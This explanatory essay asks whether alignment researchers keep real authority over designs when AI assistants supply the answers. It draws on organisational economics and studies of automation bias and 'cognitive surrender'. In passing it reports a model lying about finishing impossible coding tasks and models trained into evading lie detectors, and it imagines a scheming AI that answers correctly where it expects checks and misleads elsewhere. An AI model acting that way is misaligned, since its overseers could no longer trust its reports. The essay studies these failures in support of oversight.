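# Human authority over alignment research when AI supplies the answers

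## How a researcher can own a design that an AI helped to make

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Researchers in AI companies, universities, charities and government bodies look for training methods that give a model a desirable property, such as honesty, and for tests that reveal whether the model has it. Much of their daily work is ordinary empirical science, such as running experiments, writing code and debating what a graph means. They now hand a lot of this to AI systems but keep the right to decide what goes into the finished work.

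An engineer can load a test beam until it breaks, but alignment researchers can't safely put a very capable AI somewhere it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, signals inside the model's computations, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the property that matters. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely it is that a system is safe in the respect examined.

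An alignment design is the complete plan that leads to such an estimate. It contains a training method, tests, thresholds that turn test scores into verdicts, and an argument that the result is safe. Suppose a researcher wants to make a language model honest. She fine-tunes it, which means she continues its training, on a set of truthful answers. She then asks it questions designed to elicit lies and runs its replies through a lie detector, a program that scores how likely each reply is to be a lie. Her threshold is the score above which a reply counts as a lie. She argues that the detector catches most lies and now flags very few replies, so the model is honest enough to release. Her conclusion depends on every part of the design. For example, raising the threshold would reduce the number of flagged replies without changing the model.

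Suppose she keeps this plan but asks an AI which honesty test to use, where to set the threshold, whether it can write the analysis code, and what the results mean.

### An AI that only answers

The idea of using a powerful AI in this way is older than the systems that now make it practical. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined "Oracle AI", which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned that an AI much more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. An oracle would leave people to act on its answers. Armstrong and his colleagues still thought that even so narrow a system presents considerable challenges, and they criticised various methods of controlling it.

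The appeal of an oracle depends on the usually unstated assumption that a person who acts on an answer has judged it. If an engineer asks an oracle which valve to open, and opens it with no idea whether the answer is right, the plant ends up in the same state as if the oracle had controlled the valve. Her involvement adds a short delay and a chance to refuse, but she has no basis for deciding whether to refuse. Limiting a machine to answering questions keeps people in charge only to the extent that they can tell good answers from bad ones.

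Today's AI research assistants write and run code as well as answer questions, but the intended division of labour is similar. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, AI agents carry out fairly open-ended tasks, such as optimising a model against a measure of alignment, building test environments and monitoring other models for misbehaviour. People set the targets and broad directions and assemble the overall safety assessment, so in principle they keep the judgment.

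The line between the work people delegate to an AI and the judgments they keep does not hold up very well. Bowkis and colleagues take the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI probes a model for bad behaviour. Although the job looks clear-cut, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a situation that might bring them out, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the findings. Those choices affect the larger judgments that people believe they have kept, such as whether the experiment was valid.

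### The right to decide and the ability to decide

Economists have studied a version of this problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their interests are not too far apart, she will rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, because a project she chose with less knowledge might turn out far worse.

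Their model makes this precise. The boss learns the value of the available projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*; learning costs each of them effort. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

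*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*αB*.

In the first term she knows enough to choose for herself. In the second she does not, and the subordinate's proposal goes through. As an invented example, if the boss informs herself one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate's proposal prevails in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the boss had the right to refuse every one. Giving the boss more work lowers *E* and raises that share. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

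In alignment research, a researcher has formal design authority if she has the recognised right to decide what goes into a design, whoever did the thinking behind it. She has effective design authority if she can make the design follow her own judgment, which includes noticing and rejecting wrong answers. She does not need to produce the answers herself. For example, she may be unable to write the analysis code and still have effective authority over it, as long as she would notice if its output were wrong.

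The comparison with a firm is imperfect, and most of the differences should worry the researcher. The boss in the economists' model loses out because her subordinate wants something slightly different, but an AI with the same aims as the researcher can still lead a design astray by being mistaken. The subordinate also has good reason to admit when he has learned nothing, since recommending a project at random could hurt him too. AI systems are less dependable about admitting this. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its GPT-5.5 model lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

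### Where a decision can slip away

Authority over a design can pass to the AI when someone frames the question, chooses among the options, or approves the answer.

Framing comes first and gets the least attention. A researcher who asks an AI which honesty test to use has already decided to measure honesty. If she asks how to evaluate her model, the AI chooses what to measure, and her later questions will follow from that choice.

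A choice among options depends on who drew up the list. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority reports only "a subset (of his choice)" of what he has learned, and the party with formal authority chooses from that and whatever she has learned on her own. A researcher who receives three candidate tests and a recommendation from an AI is in a similar position. She may weigh the three carefully and never hear of a fourth that would have suited her purpose better.

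Approving a design is only part of having authority over it. By the time a researcher approves it, the framing of the question and the list of options may have left only one sensible choice. Laboratories may be tempted to treat approval as the whole of authority because it is the easiest part to record.

### Four answers and what depends on them

Published work on honesty shows that a lot can depend on each of the researcher's four questions, even though they sound like technical matters that a busy person would delegate without a second thought.

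The choice of test can determine whether a study measures honesty or only accuracy, meaning whether the model has its facts right. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that conflicts with what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. Its test first puts a model under pressure to misstate a fact, for instance by giving it a job in which the truth would be embarrassing. It then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, to establish what the model believes, and checks whether the answer given under pressure conflicts with that belief. Ren and colleagues found that many supposed honesty tests skip the step about belief and so in effect measure accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If the AI recommends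 an accuracy test, the researcher's fine-tuning may improve the score by teaching the model some facts without making it any less ready to lie.

Even among proper tests of lying, whoever picks the scenarios has a large influence on the result. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from openly available models in a dozen settings. In scenarios about sandbagging, where a model hides an ability or underperforms on purpose, every model lied more than 76% of the time. In scenarios about sycophancy, where a model gives up its stated belief to agree with the user, the rates stayed below roughly 32%.

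A low threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. A common convention is to set it so that the detector flags about 1% of ordinary, innocent replies. If the researcher later trains the model against the detector, penalising whatever it flags, the threshold she took from the AI could help to determine whether the model becomes more truthful or merely harder to catch. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that such training can produce either honesty or evasion, and lists a high rate of caught lies among the conditions for honesty.

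The analysis code can hide a decision of the same sort. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce a well-known lie detector from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The published description implied averaging the detector's scores over all the words of each reply, then finding the threshold that flags 1% of innocent replies. The released code instead pooled the scores of individual words from every reply and took the threshold from that pool. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%, although Cooney and colleagues remark that one would not expect the difference to matter much. They do not attribute the mistake to an AI assistant, and anybody could have made it. A researcher who had asked an AI for this code and read it through might well have seen nothing wrong with it.

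The last of the four questions is what the results mean. It is the least technical and probably the easiest to answer badly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Chinese Qwen models were fine-tuned to be more honest. A standard set of chat examples raised their honesty scores, which might suggest that ordinary chat training encourages honesty. The research team then had DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrite the replies in that set, and most of the gain disappeared. They concluded that the original examples may have shifted the models towards non-Chinese values. An analyst who saw only the higher scores could have settled on the first explanation.

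A low count of detected lies can also mislead. Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt induced with lies that training had instilled. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. The detector from 2025 scored 0.85 on the prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. If the researcher's model has learned to lie in training, her detector may flag almost nothing, which would make her argument look strong even though the model lies.

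### Signing everything, deciding little

Suppose she accepts all four answers. The AI proposes a test that it calls an honesty test but that measures accuracy, a conventional threshold, some tidy code and a paragraph concluding that the training worked. Each answer is plausible and comes with reasons. She reads them, perhaps asks for a clearer chart, and approves. She has kept her formal authority, because nobody overrode her, she could have refused at any stage, and the design carries her name. But she contributed only the goal of an honest model and her approval of each answer.

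A colleague might approve the same four kinds of answer after understanding why the test had to establish the model's beliefs and trying the code on replies she already knew to be lies. The two researchers' records would differ only when an answer was wrong, because the colleague would have some chance of stopping it.

There are reasons to suspect that the less attentive case is common. People tend to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing information themselves (automation bias), and some claims about alignment are hard for anyone to check, however careful. These reasons don't establish how much authority a researcher actually loses by asking an AI. The question is whether she still really owns a design when she accepts answers she cannot evaluate and, if she doesn't, which working habits and institutional tests could make her judgment decisive again.

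## When approving an AI's answer is a real decision

The researcher who approves everything and the colleague who understands what she approves differ in how they treat wrong answers. A reviewer can be described by the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she accepts, which is 100% minus her detection rate. If the two shares are equal, her approval gives no information about whether an answer is right. For example, a reviewer who rejects one answer in twenty at random accepts 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Her rejections may look like diligence, but she is a rubber stamp. The wider the gap between the two shares, the more informative her approval is.

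Suppose the researcher asks her AI assistant 40 questions while making a design. In this invented example, 10% of the answers are wrong, and she accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. On average she accepts 34.2 of the 36 right answers and 2.4 of the 4 wrong ones, so about 6.6% of the answers she accepts are wrong. Each question has a 6% chance (10% × 60%) of adding a wrong answer to the design. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%.

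| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Chance that at least one wrong answer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 95% | 95% | 10% | 98% |
| The researcher | 95% | 60% | 6.6% | 92% |
| A careful colleague | 95% | 10% | 1.2% | 33% |

Her review removes about a third of the errors from the answers she accepts, which helps, but it barely changes the odds that the design contains a mistake. She would have to catch nearly 99% of the wrong answers to bring those odds below 5%.

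In practice the errors probably wouldn't be independent. An assistant with a mistaken idea of honesty might give bad answers about the test, the threshold, and the results. This clustering makes a design with no errors more likely, but when errors do occur, they are consistent with one another and so harder to spot.

Counting refusals would not help a laboratory much. Out of 40 answers, the rubber stamp refuses two on average, the researcher three or four, and the colleague five or six. To tell them apart, someone has to know which answers were wrong. The gap also doesn't fully describe a reviewer. One who accepts 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has the same 35-point gap as the researcher, but only 1.4% of what she accepts is wrong, and she rejects most of the right answers.

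According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an approver must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it up to someone else. Otherwise the checkpoint "risks becoming ceremonial". Explanations and confidence scores don't fix this by themselves, since they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Even a researcher with these powers has to make an effort to use them, and how much effort she makes depends on how good she thinks her assistant is.

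### Why a better-informed assistant gets less scrutiny

The model of the boss and the subordinate explains the connection. In Aghion and Tirole, the boss pays a cost *g*(*E*) for her chance *E* of being informed. A little more effort gains her the difference between *B*, her payoff when she is informed, and *eαB*, what she can expect from the subordinate's proposal when she is not. She keeps informing herself until that gain equals the extra cost:

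(1 − *αe*)·*B* = *g*′(*E*).

If the subordinate becomes better informed, *e* rises and the left-hand side shrinks. The superior's own knowledge is then less useful to her, so she acquires less of it.

Suppose that informing herself with probability *E* costs her *BE*²/2. This form is chosen for convenience; the economists assume that the marginal cost grows without limit as she approaches certainty. With this cost, the rule becomes *E* = 1 − *αe*. Let the congruence *α*, which measures how well their interests match, be 0.9. If the subordinate is informed half the time, she informs herself with probability 0.55. If he is informed 95% of the time, her probability falls to about 0.15. The share of cases in which his proposal prevails because only he is informed rises from about 23% to 81%.

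She is being sensible rather than lazy, because her payoff after effort rises from 0.60*B* to 0.87*B* and the projects she ends up with are better on average. A researcher who reads her assistant's answers less closely after each upgrade may be just as sensible.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) modelled a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more to find out before acting. They measured the quality of the final decision and left out the effort spent reaching it. In their model, advice can make the average decision worse even if the person interprets it correctly, but only when there are three or more possibilities, not when there are just two (say the code has a bug or it doesn't).

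One example is a treatment that helps low-risk patients slightly, helps severe cases a lot and harms a third group. An AI's advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved her choice. As the advice becomes more informative, her decisions can get worse before they get better.

When the researcher sees very few flagged replies, there are at least three possible explanations. Her model may have become honest, it may have learned to evade the detector, or the detector may never have worked on this kind of lie. If the assistant makes one explanation look unlikely, she may stop investigating before she has distinguished between the other two. Chen and colleagues prove that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

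### Where the comparison with a firm breaks down

The boss could sensibly put in less effort because she knew her subordinate's interests were highly congruent with her own. Aghion and Tirole take this congruence as given. In alignment research it is unknown, so a researcher deciding how closely to check her AI assistant needs an answer to something very like her own research question.

A boss who misjudges congruence can lose a lot. Suppose she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, and the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. She makes little effort to inform herself, as would be best at 0.9, and expects a payoff of 0.87*B*, but gets 0.38*B*. Had she known the true congruence, she would have informed herself with probability 0.72 and got 0.54*B*. If the congruence is actually −1, so that his favourite project harms her as much as her own would benefit her, the same mistake leaves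 her with a loss of 0.68*B*.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole mention very negative congruence as a possible reason for a boss to keep formal authority. That authority protects her only if she uses it, and a boss who wrongly believes congruence is high will keep it but still approve the bad project.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this economics to AI decision support, makes a similar point using later work by Dessein. Handing over decisions to gain someone's information is efficient only when their preferences are close enough to one's own.

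The model also assumes that each party learns everything or nothing, but a researcher can partly check an answer and believe she has checked it fully.

In a firm, light supervision motivates the subordinate, who works harder on proposals that his boss is unlikely to overrule. Aghion and Tirole even find that a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded, since she then can't interfere too much. There is no obvious reason to expect an AI assistant to try harder when nobody overrules it, so this argument for light supervision mostly doesn't apply to AI.

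When AI supplies the answers, the researcher is the person who needs motivating. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans studied an employer who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI. An employer who wants the person to make an effort is more likely to give that person the authority, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased one. This is uncomfortable for a laboratory, because the assistant that keeps its researchers alert may not be the best one available.

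One useful part of the model still applies to AI. In another footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who has learned nothing but knows that one of the plausible projects would lose her money. If her subordinate can give her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a researcher who can't judge a threshold can withhold approval until she sees the detector's scores on replies she knows are lies.

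### When a check pays for itself

Asking for that evidence takes time. A check is worth making when

error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a researcher should spend checking each AI draft. In the main example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours later. The first minute of checking therefore has about an 18% chance of finding an error if there is one. If 10% of the answers are wrong, that minute saves an expected 0.1 × 0.18 × 590 minutes, or nearly eleven. Later minutes save less, because an answer that has survived some checking is less likely to be wrong, and the researcher should stop after about twelve minutes.

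At that point the chance that the answer contains an error she has missed is about 0.85%. This is the time it takes to find an error divided by the loss avoided (5 ÷ 590), so it does not depend on the assistant's error rate. If Lijo's model is roughly right, a laboratory that upgrades its assistant will spend less time checking designs but will leave just as many errors in them, until the assistant errs less than 0.85% of the time and checking is no longer worthwhile.

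The calculation changes if other people bear most of the loss from a missed error. Suppose the researcher loses only one of the ten hours, and the rest fall on colleagues who build on her design or on users of the model she approved. Her break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, she has no reason to check its answers.

Over 40 answers she saves about eight hours. The design then contains four wrong answers on average, which take 40 hours to undo, including 36 hours of other people's time. The chance that at least one wrong answer gets in is over 98%, compared with about 29% if she had checked as though every hour were her own. Each shortcut was reasonable from her point of view, but together they leave her with almost no control over the content of the design.

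In alignment work, a reviewer who approves an AI's answer without checking it saves time immediately, but the loss may come later, for instance when a dishonest model is already in use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the result across an economy, where the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, and the pressure to automate encourages people to deploy unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

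People can check AI answers too little even without psychological bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who rationally choose how much to delegate and how hard to check, and finds that delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution. In its illustrative setting, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker stops checking sooner than the institution would want.

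They also found that delegation can change suddenly. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in her ability to catch errors, or a small improvement in the AI, can switch her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it. A laboratory may therefore get no gradual warning that it is losing control.

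Someone who could do better than the AI may still accept its answer to save effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds her own chance minus *λ*/(*γ* + *β*), where *λ* is the effort of working the answer out, *γ* the reward for being right and *β* the penalty for being wrong. With a reward and a penalty of 10 each and an effort of 3, she accepts an AI answer that has a 71% chance of being right even if her own would have had an 85% chance.

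All these calculations use the checker's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Say the researcher thinks her assistant errs 1% of the time when it really errs 10% of the time. In Lijo's example, she seems to save about 12 minutes per answer, but she loses about 33 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose her only about 7 minutes. Someone unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards overestimating it.

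Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When told that the drafter made errors at a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The test was small and its subject was an AI, so it provides little direct evidence about people.

Answers to some of the researcher's questions take much more work to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even under full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when it extracts fields from documents, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The researcher can run analysis code on known lies in a few minutes. To check a paragraph about what the results mean, she may have to redo most of the analysis,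 so under the cost-benefit rule she will be tempted to skip that check first.

### The case for deferring

Sometimes it is correct to accept answers unchecked, as people do every day with doctors and auditors. The strongest philosophical defence comes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, and Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls it the track record argument. If an adviser is right more often than you are on some kind of question, following the adviser maximises your chance of being right. In Raz's words, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Mixing in your own opinion moves the rate back towards yours. Zagzebski concludes that the authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them, a view known as preemptionism.

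On average, the researcher refuses 3.4 of the 40 answers, of which 1.8 are right and 1.6 are wrong. If she then answers those questions herself, she has to get 53% of them right just to match the result of accepting everything, and she may well fall short on questions she can't evaluate. Refusing an answer helps her more if it leads to a further check or another adviser than if it leads to her own guess.

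So a person who accepts every answer can be a rubber stamp by the two-rate test and still be acting rationally. In that case, all the assurance comes from what she knows about the adviser, and her approval adds none.

Critics of preemptionism object that it requires people to defer completely to an authority, even though they may know something the authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. It is unclear from the story whether the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons, and Bocheński had no way to tell.

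Defenders reply that an authority will usually have considered a layperson's reasons already, so adding them again would count them twice. Jäger answers that even when the authority agrees with you, two independent reasons support a belief better than one. He adds that deference can leave you without understanding, a good that authorities such as teachers are supposed to pass on. That loss of understanding matters for effective design authority, because a researcher who doesn't understand why her test has to establish the model's beliefs will not notice when the next test fails to do so.

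Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that these objections become more serious when the adviser is an AI. Its reasoning is often opaque, and it lacks the signs by which people notice a human expert's failures, such as hesitation. Lange proposes a middle position. The user should defer by default to an AI with an established advantage, but treat its output as one weighty reason among others, and hold back in four situations:

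- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that predictive accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. The track record argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only an adviser that is reliably better than the person asking and some way for that person to know it.

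### What she would have to know about the adviser

She needs to know the assistant's error rate on the kind of question she is asking, measured on answers that somebody checked independently. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a model of how much authority an organisation should give to an AI's recommendations, likewise bases trust mainly on externally validated evidence, not on the system's stated confidence. Lange's standard also requires continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when deference is no longer warranted. Few current systems easily meet it, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

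Such evidence takes many audits to gather. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, but to be 95% confident that an assistant is below that rate, someone must audit 352 of its drafts and find no errors. If the researcher audited all 40 of the AI's answers and found no errors, she could conclude only that the error rate was below about 7%.

She also needs to know that the assistant is sincere. Baril explains, in a review of Zagzebski's book, also called *Epistemic Authority*, that believing something because someone told you so requires trusting that they are sincere as well as accurate. Zagzebski presumes that other people are sincere because they are basically like oneself. If I naturally tell the truth unless I have a special reason not to, I can presume that they do too. Nobody can assume this about an AI, and the results on the MASK benchmark showed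 that an accurate AI need not be honest.

Insincerity would also undermine the audit. The 352 clean drafts are evidence about the unaudited drafts because the two groups are presumably similar. But a scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal, might answer correctly wherever it expected someone to check and mislead only where it expected nobody could. The researcher could not then use its excellent record on checkable questions to judge its other answers.

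## Why people accept wrong answers from machines

A reviewer who weighs whether each check is worth the effort will knowingly let some errors through. But people also accept errors they could have caught at a glance, even from machines they know to be fallible. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits, and distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission.

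An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the researcher asks her assistant to read 5,000 of her model's replies and flag the suspicious ones. If it overlooks a lie and she reads only the flagged replies, she makes an omission error. If it tells her that the training worked, and she writes this down although a table in the same folder shows otherwise, she makes a commission error. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards because she never had an answer to reject, so a laboratory that counted only the wrong answers she rejected would miss them.

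### Gauges that were always right

The best-known error rates come from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

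Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which some students had a computer aid and others did not. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also obeyed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

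An inflated opinion of the aid can't explain this, because the students who used it estimated that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when it was actually 94% reliable. They also reported working just as hard as the students without it. They were no better with the joystick, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not improve the rest of their flying.

Students with the aid still did better on average, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided students scored 83.0 and the others 71.9. Subtracting these from the totals gives 5.6 for the aided students and 11.8 for the others on the 12 events where it failed. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop being useful on average once it failed on about one event in five. A laboratory that compared only average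 scores would see an improvement and miss that its staff had become half as good at handling the aid's failures.

A fairly reliable aid has this effect because students gain nothing by checking it when it is right. Each time it announces a real event, a student who ignores the gauge gets the same result as one who looks, with less effort. After dozens of such events, students have little reason to keep looking. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this complacency in 2010 and traced it largely to attention. Operators neglect the automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. That makes sense if attention is the cause, since experts can't look in two places at once either.

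Skitka and her colleagues suggested other causes. People slack off when they share a job, and they may treat the computer as another member of the team. They may also see it as an authority that knows more than they do. Aviation Today also cites self-doubt, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he missed something. The same could easily happen to a researcher who returns to a project after her assistant has worked on it for a week.

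Professional pilots behaved much like the students. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

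Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of highly automated aircraft were likely to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that were not there. So a researcher's sincere account of how she checked an answer is weak evidence that she checked it.

### A chatbot with planted errors

A cockpit aid issues short instructions, but a language model also gives reasons and answers almost any question. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a language model's answers in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

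The participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten cents first.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

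Those two rates differ by only 13 points, compared with 35 for the researcher in the invented 40-question example. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and that confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

The figure of 80% probably overstates how much harm the chatbot did. People chose when to consult it, perhaps mostly when they had no idea of the answer. Its wrong answers were also answers that many people would have reached without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because it compares people with and without the chatbot on the same puzzles.

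A 30-second limit on each puzzle made participants less accurate but did not reliably change how well they told right advice from wrong. They got better at this when they earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without the payment and feedback, but still accepted the other 58%. These conditions were far better than a researcher can expect, because the feedback was instant and always accurate. A researcher may wait months to find out that a threshold was wrong, if she ever does.

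People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who did well on a short test of reasoning followed them less often. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw calls the work "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". He also points out that cognitive surrender can improve accuracy if the AI is good.

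### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also let people decline to answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model was almost always wrong.

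In one experiment, participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. Across the experiments without prize money, people with access to AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. Since the AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without AI.

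Marcoccia and her colleagues then offered ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded people of this at every question. People without AI declined 41% of the questions, up from 32%, and people with AI declined 8%, up from 2%. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people request it.

The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but that seems too strong, since the participants had little way of knowing this. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Anyone who assumed that the AI was right more often than not had a good reason to answer. The experiments show that people misplaced their trust, and that the AI's fluent answers gave no sign that they were wrong. Marcoccia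 and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

The finding matters for alignment because "we can't tell" is often the correct conclusion from the evidence. A researcher working alone might leave open why very few replies were flagged, since there are several possible explanations. If her assistant writes a confident paragraph favouring one of them, she may well accept it and feel surer than before.

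### Checks that only confirm the answer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, makes extra checking a less dependable remedy for wrong answers than it might seem. A researcher who has seen her AI assistant's answer and thinks it is probably right may interpret the evidence in its favour.

This bias is a particular problem for scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that evaluators may assume an AI is highly competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it, and may then assume that it is well aligned.

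In the first experiment, 192 people answered four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants first gave their own answers, then questioned the AI freely, using interrogation techniques the experimenters had suggested, and could then change their answers.

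Talking to the AI raised the probability people assigned to its answer from 0.53 to 0.81. They moved towards the answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But their final accuracy was 71%, better than the 55% they managed alone and worse than the AI's 75%.

Each of the 192 people met one wrong answer, and 72 of them ended up with the right one, which works out to a detection rate of about 38%. They accepted about 82% of the right answers. The 38% overstates how well people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. Only 40 people, about 21% of the 192, reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the AI told them.

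In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the topic online. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. This undermines an assumption in Lijo's calculation of how long to check a draft, that each minute of checking might expose an error but can't entrench it. If checking can entrench an error, twelve minutes could leave a researcher worse off than none, because she would now defend the wrong answer.

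Earlier work was more optimistic about simple conversation as a method of oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that participants probably did well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AI systems improve.

### Doctors in their own field

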